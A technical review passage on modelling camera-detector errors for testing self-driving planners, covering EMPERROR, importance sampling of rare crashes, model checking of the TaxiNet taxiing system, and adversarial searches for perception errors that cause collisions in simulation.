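#### Generating a list of detections

With W for the true objects and M for the map, the model generates a list in two steps:

z_n ~ Normal(μ_n(W, M), σ_n(W, M)) for each query n

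B̃ = f(Z, W, M)

In the first step, the network's prior encoder uses attention layers to relate the queries to one another and to the map, then computes the mean μ and spread σ of each latent variable from the result. A car behind a truck may therefore get a wider spread than a car in the open. The program then draws the random numbers.

In the second step, the decoder f combines each query with its random numbers, applies further attention layers, and outputs a box and a score for every class. The decoder is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the set of latent variables, Z. Boxes with a confidence below 0.2 are discarded.

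Given the scene, the random draws for different queries are independent. But the attention layers in the decoder let the draw for one car influence the boxes of its neighbours, so a whole row of parked cars can still turn or shift together.

#### Training

A recording contains only one detector output per scene, although the detector could plausibly have made many different errors. If the training program drew an error pattern at random and penalised every difference from the recorded boxes, it would penalise plausible patterns that happened not to occur, and the model would drift towards an average error.

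EMPERROR avoids this with a second encoder, the posterior encoder, which receives the detector's actual boxes as well as the scene. From these it infers latent variables that describe the errors that did occur. The decoder learns to rebuild the boxes from those variables, while the prior encoder learns to produce a similar distribution without access to the boxes. Once training ends, the posterior encoder is no longer needed. This arrangement is a conditional variational autoencoder, and its loss has two terms:

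L = L_recon + β × L_JS

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilt the detector's list:

L_recon = Σ_matched (|b̃_i − b̂_j| + Σ_c BCE(s̃_ic, ŝ_jc)) − Σ_unmatched Σ_c log(1 − s̃_ic)

Here b̃_i holds the position, size and other numbers of generated box i, and b̂_j holds the same numbers for the detector's box j. The s terms are the boxes' scores for each class c. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the two scores agree. The last sum pushes the score of every unmatched generated box towards zero, which effectively removes the box from the list.

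The matching determines which error each query learns. The program first pairs the detector's boxes with true objects, and each paired box becomes the target for that object's query. It then assigns the leftover boxes to the remaining queries at the lowest total matching cost. In the example of the van at 30 m and 34 m, one report goes to the van's query and the other to a spare query, so the model can learn duplicates.

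The second term, L_JS, is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and measures how far apart the two encoders' distributions are. The more common choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, encourages the prior encoder to cover everything the posterior encoder produces, even if it also includes patterns that never occur. L_JS penalises those extra patterns too. Hanselmann and colleagues give this term a small weight, β = 0.01.

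#### Why the detector must not know the recordings

Detectors do better on the images they trained on than on new ones. An error model fitted to a detector's errors on its training images would learn errors that are too few and too small, and a planner tested with that model would look safer than it is on the road. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore trained the detectors on one part of the nuScenes training data, ran them on another part to collect errors for EMPERROR, and evaluated everything on the official validation scenes. Ju and colleagues likewise used only data that their detectors had not trained on. This precaution leaves less training data for each model, because the labelled recordings have to be split between the detector and the error model.

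### The match to three detectors

The evaluation covered three camera-based detectors: DETR3D, which works from a single moment, and BEVFormer and StreamPETR, which carry information forward in time. The yardstick was the cumulative absolute difference (CD). Lowering a detector's confidence threshold raises its recall, the share of true objects it finds, and usually lowers its precision, the share of its reports that are correct. CD compares the detector's curve with the error model's over all levels of recall r:

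CD = ∫ |m_detector(r) − m_model(r)| dr

Here m can be precision or the average error in position, heading or velocity. Zero means that the curves coincide. The table gives EMPERROR's value first and then the best value that any of the simpler models achieved on that measure:

| Detector | Precision | Position | Heading | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.038 / 0.052 | 0.053 / 0.116 | 0.060 / 0.059 | 0.133 / 0.204 |
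| BEVFormer | 0.046 / 0.068 | 0.069 / 0.142 | 0.069 / 0.061 | 0.044 / 0.145 |
| StreamPETR | 0.056 / 0.066 | 0.109 / 0.122 | 0.087 / 0.088 | 0.046 / 0.089 |

The best of the simpler models were networks that perturb each object separately, given its true state and, in most versions, how much of it is visible. EMPERROR matches precision, position and velocity more closely than they do for all three detectors. It has no advantage in heading, where a per-object network is ahead for BEVFormer and practically level for the other two, although the paper reports consistent improvements in all metrics. This is a little surprising because in one of the paper's two illustrated scenes, a parking area, the per-object model gives grouped cars implausible headings. The average heading error may not reflect whether neighbouring cars are wrong in the same way.

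When Hanselmann and colleagues removed the 128 spare queries, the precision gap for DETR3D rose from 0.038 to 0.051 and the position gap from 0.053 to 0.115. Both nearly equal the values for the best per-object networks, so most of EMPERROR's lead on these two measures seems to come from its ability to add boxes, and little from its more elaborate view of the scene. Its velocity gap, however, was smaller than the per-object networks' even without the spare queries, at 0.182 compared with 0.204. Doubling the number of spare queries brought no clear benefit.

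CD's weakness as a measure of realism is that it compares two sets of averages, each calculated against the true objects, rather than the two lists of boxes themselves. A model that missed as many pedestrians as the real system, but different ones, could still get an excellent score. Wong's comparison was stricter in this respect because it checked the simulated boxes against the real system's boxes scene by scene.

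### A planner on the generated errors

A planner should do about as well on the error model's output as on the detector's if the model is a fair substitute. Hanselmann and colleagues tested this by training a planner to imitate human drivers, with a separate copy for each detector's output. In an open-loop test, they counted how often the planned path for the next three seconds hit another object. To generate the planner's input from the error model, they set every latent variable to its mean, which gives the model's most likely output.

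| Detector | Collision rate on the detector's output | Collision rate on EMPERROR's output |
|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% |

The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's also agreed to within 2 cm, at about 1.25 m. The small excess in collisions at least errs on the side of caution.

These similar totals are weaker evidence than they look. They do not show that the planner collided in the same scenes, which Wong's overlap figure was designed to check. The test also did not include a run on the true objects. If the planner also hit something in 3.3% of cases with perfect inputs, almost any mild error model would pass. Finally, the test used only the most likely output, which left out the random variation that sets EMPERROR apart from earlier whole-scene models. Unusual draws matter most when testers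 search the model for errors that cause a crash, and the close agreement in the table is no evidence about those draws.

The results also come from a single dataset and only from camera-based detectors. A lidar detector's phantoms may have different causes, such as spray or reflections. Whatever the sensor, EMPERROR's inputs are a list of road users and a map, so it can learn how often puddles or billboards produce phantoms but can't predict which ones will.

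### Errors over time

EMPERROR draws a new error pattern for each frame without reference to the last one. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) also assumes that the perceived state at each step depends only on the true state at that step. Hanselmann and colleagues report that EMPERROR's errors nevertheless look consistent over a sequence. That is plausible, since the scene changes little between frames and the most likely errors therefore change little too. But their evidence is a set of visualisations, which do not measure how long a missed object stays missing.

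How long an error lasts can determine the outcome, as it did in the car-following runs of Piazzoni and colleagues. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds at a time, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

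Newer work does carry errors forward in time, though without the rest of what EMPERROR offers. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, describe the position error n of a tracked pedestrian as a random walk with a pull towards its average μ:

n_(t+1) = n_t − θ(n_t − μ)Δt + σ√Δt × ξ

The factor θ sets the strength of the pull, Δt is the time step and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The program draws σ separately for each pedestrian from a distribution fitted to a real tracker's errors. The reported position wanders smoothly, as it does with a real tracker. But each pedestrian's error is independent of the others, and the formula doesn't produce phantoms or missed detections. It also has a different purpose, which is to supply noisy training data for programs that forecast where pedestrians will walk.

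### Planners without an object list

UniAD has no object list through which EMPERROR's boxes could enter, because its perception layers pass a large grid of internal features to its planning layers. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest generating features instead of boxes as a next step. Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSim*, have since built a simulator that does so, though with the aim of avoiding image rendering and not of modelling errors as such. It predicts the features F at time t from the previous features, the surrounding road users A, the map M and the car's own motion e:

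F_t ≈ f(F_(t−1), A_t, M_t, e_t)

For UniAD, the program first shifts the previous grid to allow for the car's movement, and a network then predicts what else has changed. UniAD's unmodified planning layers then use the resulting grid. Each step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds.

Wu and colleagues run the same planning layers on the predicted features and on features from real images, then measure the distance between the two planned paths. A good simulation therefore has to reproduce the real system's errors, such as failing to detect a cyclist. On nuScenes and on NavSim, another driving benchmark, the predicted features preserved the planner's behaviour about as well as simulated images did, and often better.

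The UniAD version of FlowSim is deterministic, like Wong's network, so it predicts only one future per scene. A version for another driving system, TransFuser, starts from random noise and could in principle produce several. Both versions also need features from a real recording, so they can't simulate a scene that an engineer has only sketched. When the program feeds each prediction into the next, its inaccuracies build up. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second mode that predicts every later moment directly from the recorded features. This stops the build-up, but successive simulated frames no longer depend on each other, so missing an object in one frame has no effect on the next.

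## Estimating how often perception errors lead to a crash

With an error model, each simulated run takes little compute, but a good planner crashes so rarely that even a large number of runs may not include a crash. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in 2,000 simulated cut-ins. In each one, another vehicle merged into the truck's lane while random noise shifted its perceived position. The runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a collision rate as high as one in 670 cut-ins.

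### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, draws errors at their real frequencies and counts the crashes. If the true crash probability is p, the estimate from N independent runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

relative error ≈ 1/√(pN)

In N runs, each with probability p of a crash, the expected number of crashes is pN. The accuracy of an estimate of p depends on how many crashes the tester sees. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 crashes. If p is 10^−6, that means 10^8 runs, which would take 150 years at the truck simulator's pace of 47 seconds per run. Reducing the error to 1% would take 10^10 runs.

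*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives a more extreme example. A detector misses an obstacle in 1% of images, and a crash requires it to miss the obstacle for a whole second, or 20 images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, so a tester would expect to wait 10^40 runs for one crash. Long gaps in detection are far more common if misses tend to follow misses, as in the Markov chain that Piazzoni and colleagues fitted. A crash probability as low as 10^−40 is therefore due more to the independence assumption than to the car.

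### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing errors from a distribution in which crashes are common, then correcting for having done so. Let τ stand for everything that happens in one run, P(τ) for its probability under the fitted error model, and Q(τ) for its probability under the distribution the tester samples from. Let I(τ) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is then

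p = Σ I(τ) P(τ) = Σ I(τ) [P(τ)/Q(τ)] Q(τ)

The second form is an average over runs drawn from Q. The tester can therefore estimate it from N such runs:

p ≈ (1/N) Σ_i I(τ_i) P(τ_i)/Q(τ_i)

The tester weights each crash by the ratio of its real probability to its sampled probability. If the detector's errors are the only random element in the simulation, this ratio depends only on their probabilities, so the tester can compute it without knowing how the planner works.

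Suppose a crash requires ten independent misses, each with a probability of 0.1, so that p = 10^−10. The tester instead samples misses with a probability of 0.9. A run now ends in a crash with probability 0.9^10, or 34.9%. Each crash gets a weight of (0.1/0.9)^10 = (1/9)^10, about 2.87 × 10^−10, and the average comes out right:

0.349 × 2.87 × 10^−10 = 10^−10

About 190 runs give a relative error of 10%, while plain simulation needs 10^12. Sampling misses with a probability of 1 would do better, because every run would crash with a weight of 0.1^10 and a single run would give the crash probability. In general, the ideal Q is the real distribution restricted to the runs that crash. Nobody can write it down in advance, because they would need to know which errors cause a crash and how likely those errors are.

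Without the weights, the share of runs that crash does not measure how often crashes would happen on the road. Warner and colleagues used two guided methods on the same truck and the same manoeuvre, and one produced collisions in 94.6% of its runs and the other in 3.1%. Despite the paper's title, they did not turn these shares into a failure probability. Their noise represented the largest position errors that a safety requirement would allow, rather than recorded errors. Even a weighted result would therefore have been a bound for sensors that meet the requirement, not an estimate for a particular truck.

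### Failures that the sampling distribution hides

The formula is correct on average for any Q that gives every possible crash some chance. But if Q is poorly chosen, a limited number of runs can miss the most important failures.

Suppose the car in the example can also crash when the detector reports the obstacle in all ten frames but places it in the wrong lane, which in reality happens once in a million runs. If a tester samples misses with a probability of 0.9, the probability of ten detections in a row falls from 35% to 10^−10, and the probability of this second kind of crash falls to about 3 × 10^−16 per run. The formula stays correct on average because it would give such a crash a weight of 3.5 billion, but in practice none occurs. The tester therefore reports a crash probability of 10^−10 with a small margin of error, when the true probability is 10^−6.

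*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses this coverage problem with a network that converts simple random numbers into simulation outcomes and can also run in reverse. The method searches for failures among the simple numbers, where failures are easier to cover. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead derives an error bound that holds for a finite number of runs. Such bounds often use inequalities like Hoeffding's, which depends on the largest possible weight. With a possible weight of 3.5 billion, the bound would be too wide to be useful, but the tester would notice the problem.

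Subset simulation avoids having to choose Q all at once. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the method expresses the probability of a rare event as a product of the probabilities of more frequent ones. In the ten-miss example, the tester would first estimate how often the detector misses once, then how often it misses again after one miss, and so on. Each stage has a probability of 0.1, and about 9,000 runs per stage, or 90,000 in all, would bring the total error down to 10%. Innes and Ramamoorthy considered a related technique, which repeatedly makes small random changes to the most dangerous runs, and judged it too slow when each simulator run takes appreciable time.

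### An automatic braking test

Innes and Ramamoorthy combined importance sampling with an error model fitted to a real detector. In their CARLA simulation, one car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind, until the front car stops abruptly. The follower applies its emergency brakes when its detector reports an obstacle within 10 m. A gap of less than 2 m, measured from the windscreen camera, counts as a crash. Each run has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds.

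Innes and Ramamoorthy's detector is YOLOv3, a widely used network that finds objects in camera images. It was trained on KITTI, a public collection of labelled traffic photographs. They matched its detections to 37,498 labelled obstacles, then trained a small network to predict whether the detector would find an obstacle, given its class, position, rotation and how much of it was hidden. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the small network assigns the found one the higher probability 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike Hanselmann and colleagues, Innes and Ramamoorthy do not describe keeping the detector's training images out of this step, so the small network may predict too few misses.

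#### Adapting the errors to the situation

The sampling distribution is a second small network, which receives only the distance between the two cars and returns a detection probability. At every step the program uses this probability to draw an outcome o_t, either a detection or a miss. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its steps:

weight = Π_t P(o_t | s_t) / Q(o_t | d_t)

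Here s_t is the state of the obstacle at step t, as the error model needs it, and d_t is the distance.

At first the second network imitates the error model, so crashes almost never happen and it has none to learn from. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore used the cross-entropy method, which works towards crashes in stages. The program simulates 100 runs, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, and adjusts the network to make the errors in those runs more likely. The next 100 runs come closer to a crash, so the program raises the level of danger a run must reach to be kept. After ten stages, the program stops adjusting the network and uses another 100 runs for the estimate.

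The learning step also uses the weights, which steers the network toward errors the real detector might plausibly make. Each weight is a product of 100 ratios, and these products differ so much that one run can outweigh all the others. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore raised each weight to the power 0.1, which turns weights of 10^−20 and 10^−40 into 10^−2 and 10^−4. They did this only during learning, so it does not distort the final estimate.

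The trained network leaves the detection probability at 98% to 99.9% while the cars are far apart, then gradually lowers it as they approach the distance at which a failure to brake would cause a crash.

#### The estimates

For comparison, Innes and Ramamoorthy ran plain simulation and a simple sampler that detected the obstacle with a probability of 50% at every step. The estimates are averages over ten repetitions:

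| Method | Runs for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed 50% detection | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10^−48 |
| Fixed 50% detection | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10^−44 |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10^−15 |

The simple sampler produced crashes most often, yet its estimate is more than 30 orders of magnitude below the adaptive sampler's. It also causes misses where they make no difference. Suppose the real detection rate is 99% and misses are harmless in 80 of the 100 steps. The sampler misses the obstacle in about 40 of these 80 steps, each of which multiplies the run's weight by 0.01/0.5, and detects it in the other 40, each of which multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.5. Together they reduce the weight of a typical run by a factor of about 10^56. Almost the whole estimate then depends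 on rare runs with few unnecessary misses, and a sample of 100 runs is unlikely to contain any. The reported standard error was only 18% of the estimate, so it did not indicate a problem.

The adaptive estimate has a standard error of 76%, so it gives little more than the order of magnitude. Each of the ten repetitions took about 1,200 simulations, including the runs used for learning, for a total of about 12,000. Plain simulation would need about 3 × 10^14 runs to reach the same accuracy.

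Nobody can check the figure directly, for the same reason. Innes and Ramamoorthy relied on indirect evidence, chiefly that about half the final runs crashed and that these crashes were far more probable under the error model than the ones the simple sampler found. The simple sampler's estimate also rose towards the adaptive one with more runs. These are reasonable grounds for preferring the adaptive method, but the evidence would look the same if the method had missed another way to crash. A test with a much worse detector would have been useful, because plain simulation can supply the answer in that case.

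A crash probability of 5 × 10^−15 means one crash in 200 trillion emergency stops, which is not credible for a real car. The estimate is probably this low mainly because the error model draws each step's outcome independently of the last. KITTI's separate photographs contain no information about how long a missed car stays missed. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the model also leaves out phantoms and does not take weather, time of day or reflections as inputs. They assume that its probabilities are well calibrated, and errors in those probabilities can bias the result badly when the calculation multiplies many of them together.

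Importance sampling can be used with any error model whose probabilities the tester can calculate, even if the errors are not independent. With a Markov chain, each ratio would use the probability of a miss given the outcome of the previous step. With a model like EMPERROR, the tester could change the distribution of the latent variables and weight each run by the ratio of their original probability to their new one.

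#### The choice of safety metric

The program ranks runs by danger, so it needs a score for those that did not crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy tried three scores. The first uses the smallest distance between the cars. The second averages over time, so a run where the cars stay close for longer can rank as more dangerous than one where they come closer only once. The third is a smoothed version of the minimum and falls between the other two.

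The final estimates were 5.0, 6.8 and 2.0 × 10^−15, which agree within their margins of error. Between 40% and 52% of the final runs crashed. The third score gave the lowest standard error, 27%, compared with 76% and 54% for the others. The sampling distributions differed more after three stages than after ten, so the choice of score may matter more when a tester can run only a few stages of learning.

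### Calculating the probability with a model checker

If a system has few enough states, a computer can add up every possible course of events without sampling any. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet looks at a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues reduced the distance to five values and the heading to three, then counted TaxiNet's mistakes on 11,108 labelled images. The counts for heading form this confusion matrix:

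| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a simple error model. For example, when a plane is pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet has a 30.4% probability of reporting that it is pointing left. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined the error models for distance and heading with simple rules for the controller and the plane's movement to form a Markov chain. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the probability that the plane will leave the taxiway or turn too far within a given number of steps.

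One short route to failure starts with the plane on the line and pointing straight ahead. With a probability of 26.6%, TaxiNet's estimates make the controller turn right, usually because TaxiNet has reported a heading to the left. The plane is now right of the line and pointing right. With a probability of 3.7%, the next estimates cause another right turn, which takes the heading past the limit of 35 degrees. The probability of this route is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. PRISM adds up all such routes, and a calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The calculation takes no longer for a failure with a probability of 10^−15 than for one with a probability of 1%.

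The calculation is exact, but it uses error rates estimated from a limited number of images. TaxiNet never reported a heading to the right for any of the 2,101 images of a left-pointing plane, so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero, although the data are compatible with a rate of up to 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but the software could not get beyond four steps within two hours, and they had to leave out transitions that never appeared in the data.

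The chain also assumes that, given the plane's true position, each mistake is independent of the previous one. If a shadow on the taxiway causes the first wrong turn, it may still be in view at the next step, and the probability of a second wrong turn is then higher than 3.7%. The same assumption affects the tested safeguard, which rejects a doubtful image and takes another. It rejects 17.9% of images, so the probability of three rejections in a row would be 0.6% if they were independent. If a dirty lens caused the first rejection, the second and third would be almost certain.

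#### Ranges in place of single probabilities

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that a confusion matrix can make a system look safer than it is, even with representative data, because each entry is estimated from a limited number of images and averages over different situations. In their artificial example, a detector finds an obstacle with a probability of 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. A model that groups these distances and uses 50% for both is wrong at each.

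One method replaces each detection probability with a range. It first computes a confidence interval for each distance group. If there are 20 groups, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75% to give 95% confidence that all 20 are correct. The method then widens each interval by the amount that a fitted curve changes within the group. A model checker finds the lowest probability of safety that these ranges allow. In tests of an emergency braking system with a known detector, the resulting range contained the true probability of safety for every group width tried. Without the widening, it did so only when the groups were very narrow. Narrower groups also have wider confidence intervals, because each group contains fewer recordings.

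These ranges cover uncertainty about how often the detector misses an obstacle at a given distance, but not any tendency for misses to come in long runs. If the range for a miss is 8% to 12%, the model checker's analysis does not include the possibility that the detector, after one miss, has a 90% chance of missing again.

The data can also come from an environment unlike the one where the system will run. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a similar model from recordings in one environment, then use new recordings to calculate how likely the model is to still hold in another. The guarantee therefore includes two probabilities, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe in at least 99% of runs. It weakens as the new environment becomes less like the original.

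### Replacing the whole vehicle with a polynomial

Grouping positions into a few values is too crude for many vehicles. *GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) keeps the values continuous and uses much less computation for each simulated step. In one example, a small vehicle drives between two rows of crops, using neural networks and a camera image to estimate its heading and its distance from the middle. It must stay within 23 cm of the middle and 30 degrees of the correct heading.

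GAS first builds an error model. It places the vehicle at 121 combinations of heading and distance in a simulator, renders 350 images at each with varying crops and light, and records the mean and spread of the networks' estimates. It then fits a polynomial that predicts the mean and spread for any heading and distance. GAS then fits a second polynomial, with 70 terms, to the whole chain of perception, steering and movement. This polynomial takes the vehicle's current state and two random numbers for the perception error, and returns the state a tenth of a second later.

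Running the original system 1,000 times for 100 steps took 19.5 hours, almost all of it spent on images. GAS took 8.5 hours because it needed only 42,350 images instead of 100,000. After that, 10,000 runs of the polynomial took seconds. GAS's estimate of the probability of remaining safe was statistically indistinguishable from the original system's at 99 of the 100 steps. The average speed-up over five scenarios was 3.7 times, but the two largest gains came from aircraft scenarios with no perception errors. In the three scenarios with cameras, GAS was just over twice as fast. GAS saves more time when engineers change the steering but not the perception, because they can reuse the error model and repeat the analysis within seconds.

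GAS does not reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure, although evaluating a polynomial 10^8 times is at least feasible. The accuracy of the resulting estimate is doubtful. A comparison with 1,000 runs of the original cannot confirm a probability much below one in a thousand. Rare failures also depend on the tails of the error distribution, which GAS assumes to be Gaussian. Joshi and colleagues found that a Gaussian fitted errors on real cornfield images well, but a good overall fit is little evidence that it also fits errors that occur once in a million images.

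The method also draws a new, independent error at each step, and such errors tend to cancel out over 100 steps. In a real field, the crop and the light change little from one step to the next, so a network that places the vehicle too far left in low sun will keep doing so, which steadily pushes the vehicle towards the crops.

### Perception errors as disturbances to a controller

Control engineers have long analysed machines with noisy or intermittent sensors, and two papers from 2025 apply their methods to perception error models. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, consider a car that follows another at a set distance. The vector x contains the errors in distance and relative speed, x_next is the same vector one time step later, u is the car's acceleration, and y is what the perception system reports:

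x_next = A x + B u

y = C_i x + D_i w + E_i v

The model has three kinds of perception error. The index i switches between "detected" and "missed" according to a Markov chain. The term w is Gaussian noise, drawn anew at each step, and v is a bias that can persist or drift within a known bound. The controller responds in proportion to the report, u = K_i y.

Without perception errors other than the jumps, one step multiplies x by the matrix A_i = A + B K_i C_i. The analysis looks for positive definite matrices P_i that satisfy the following condition in every mode i, where p_ij is the probability of jumping from mode i to mode j:

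Σ_j p_ij A_iᵀ P_j A_i − P_i < 0

The expression xᵀ P_i x is a weighted squared error. The condition requires it to shrink on average from one step to the next, allowing for the possible jumps. If suitable matrices exist, the average squared error stays bounded however long the car drives, and the noise and bias determine the bound. Standard software can search for the matrices without simulation.

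This analysis models dependence between errors more realistically than the TaxiNet chain or GAS, because the Markov chain allows runs of misses and the bias allows persistent errors. However, it makes strong assumptions that the car's motion is linear and that the engineer knows the jump probabilities in advance. The controller's response K_i also depends on the mode, so the controller must know when the detector has missed the car ahead. It still receives a measurement of relative speed during a miss. A planner that finds no car in its object list has neither piece of information.

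A companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* by Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), treats time as continuous and compares four controllers in two simulated tests. In both, the car ahead varied its speed, and the detector missed it for a quarter of a second at a time on average. When these misses took up about 11% of the time, all four controllers coped. When they became more frequent and took up 43% of the time, only the controller designed with the paper's method remained stable, and collisions occurred with the others. Unlike the car-following runs of Piazzoni and colleagues, these results suggest that frequent misses can be dangerous even when each one is short, at least for simple controllers.

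The analysis limits the average squared error, not the probability of a crash. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of at least d is at most the average squared error divided by d². If a crash requires a distance error of at least 5 m and the average squared error is 0.25 m², the probability of such an error at any given moment is at most 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the car's root-mean-square distance error would have to be no more than 5 mm.

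## Searching for plausible errors that make a planner fail

To know what to repair, an engineer needs an example of an error that makes the planner crash, not just the probability of a crash. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for such an example falsification. In its notation, x is the sequence of disturbances in a run (here, the perception errors) and p(x) is the likelihood of that sequence. Falsification looks for any x that ends in a failure. A second task is to find the most likely such x, and a third is to compute the total probability of all failing x.

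One example of a failure is enough to show that a planner needs repair, or to refute a claim that it tolerates every position error below half a metre. Deciding whether the car may go on the road, or which of two planners is safer when both fail somewhere, takes more than one example. Corso and colleagues say that acceptance and certification need the total probability of failure. Searching for the most likely failures is a compromise between finding any failure and estimating that total. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) favours the most likely failures over arbitrary ones because no car can avoid every possible accident.

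A planner may still be unsafe even if the search finds no errors that make it fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that falsification does not prove a system correct.

### From likely errors to a collision

Hanselmann and colleagues run such a search with EMPERROR by choosing its latent variables instead of drawing them at random. The error model and the planner are both differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each latent variable would move the planned path. It looks for latent variables that maximise

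C = −d_min + λ Σ_n log p(z_n)

Here d_min is the smallest distance between the planned path and the centre of any real object over the next three seconds. The second term penalises unlikely values of the latent variables z_n, with a weight of λ = 0.1.

The search starts from EMPERROR's most likely output, with every latent variable at its mean. It then takes up to 100 steps of gradient ascent on these variables to raise C. After each step, it clamps every variable to within κ standard deviations of its mean and checks whether the car would hit anything on the new path. It makes up to five attempts per scene, each time ignoring the object it aimed for in the previous attempt.

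The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision:

| Detector | Real detector output | Most likely EMPERROR output | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The published increase of "up to 85%" is the rise in BEVFormer's collision rate from 3.36% with EMPERROR's most likely output to 6.20% after the search. Compared with the real detector's 3.20%, the increase would be 94%, but that figure would also include the effect of the error model's inaccuracy. In absolute terms, the search added fewer than three collisions per 100 scenes. It found no collision in about 94% of scenes, either because the planner is robust there or because gradient ascent got stuck. Since gradient ascent only follows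 local improvements, the collision rates are lower bounds on what errors within the limits could cause.

The imitation-trained planner is simple. It uses only the boxes from a single moment, a map, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", so it has no tracker to smooth out a bad frame. The test is also open-loop, so it may count collisions that replanning at the next frame would have prevented. The errors mostly affected the car's speed, for example making it brake or accelerate suddenly in stationary traffic. Some collisions after sudden braking may be artefacts, because the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path when a real driver might have braked too.

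### From a collision back to good perception

Gradient ascent needs access to the planner's internals. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the British company Five AI describe a search that only needs to run the planner and observe the outcome. They adapted it from the boundary attack, a method for fooling image classifiers. The search works in the opposite direction to EMPERROR's, starting from errors bad enough to cause a crash and improving the perception as far as possible while the crash still happens. Random steps from perfect perception would not work, because nearly all small errors are harmless and so don't indicate which direction leads to a crash.

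In the first stage, the program hides one vehicle at a time for a whole run. If the car crashes, the program uses binary search to find roughly the latest start and the earliest end of the detection gap that still cause a crash. In the second stage, it turns some missed detections back into detections with small random errors in position and heading. It keeps a change if the perception score rises and the car still crashes. The search cannot add phantoms, and the tracker receives the true values of everything except position and heading.

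Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in the CARLA simulator. One computes its path by optimisation, and the other follows a lane using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. The car under test followed its own plans, while the other vehicles followed precomputed paths. Before the attack, the team tuned the system until, in each scenario, it survived 100 random draws from an error model fitted to BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar.

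The perception score in this table runs from 0 to 1. Half of it is the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with box errors, and the other half penalises the longest gap in any vehicle's track.

| Scenario | Missed detections after stage 1 | Missed detections after stage 2 | Mean position error after stage 2 | Score, stage 1 → stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.85 → 0.88 |
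| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| Overtaking | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.74 → 0.97 |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.90 → 0.97 |

The first two rows are for the lane-following planner, and the rest are for the optimising planner. In the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors averaging 12 cm were enough to cause a crash. Most of the attacks that maximised this score scored higher than BEVFusion did on any nuScenes validation scene.

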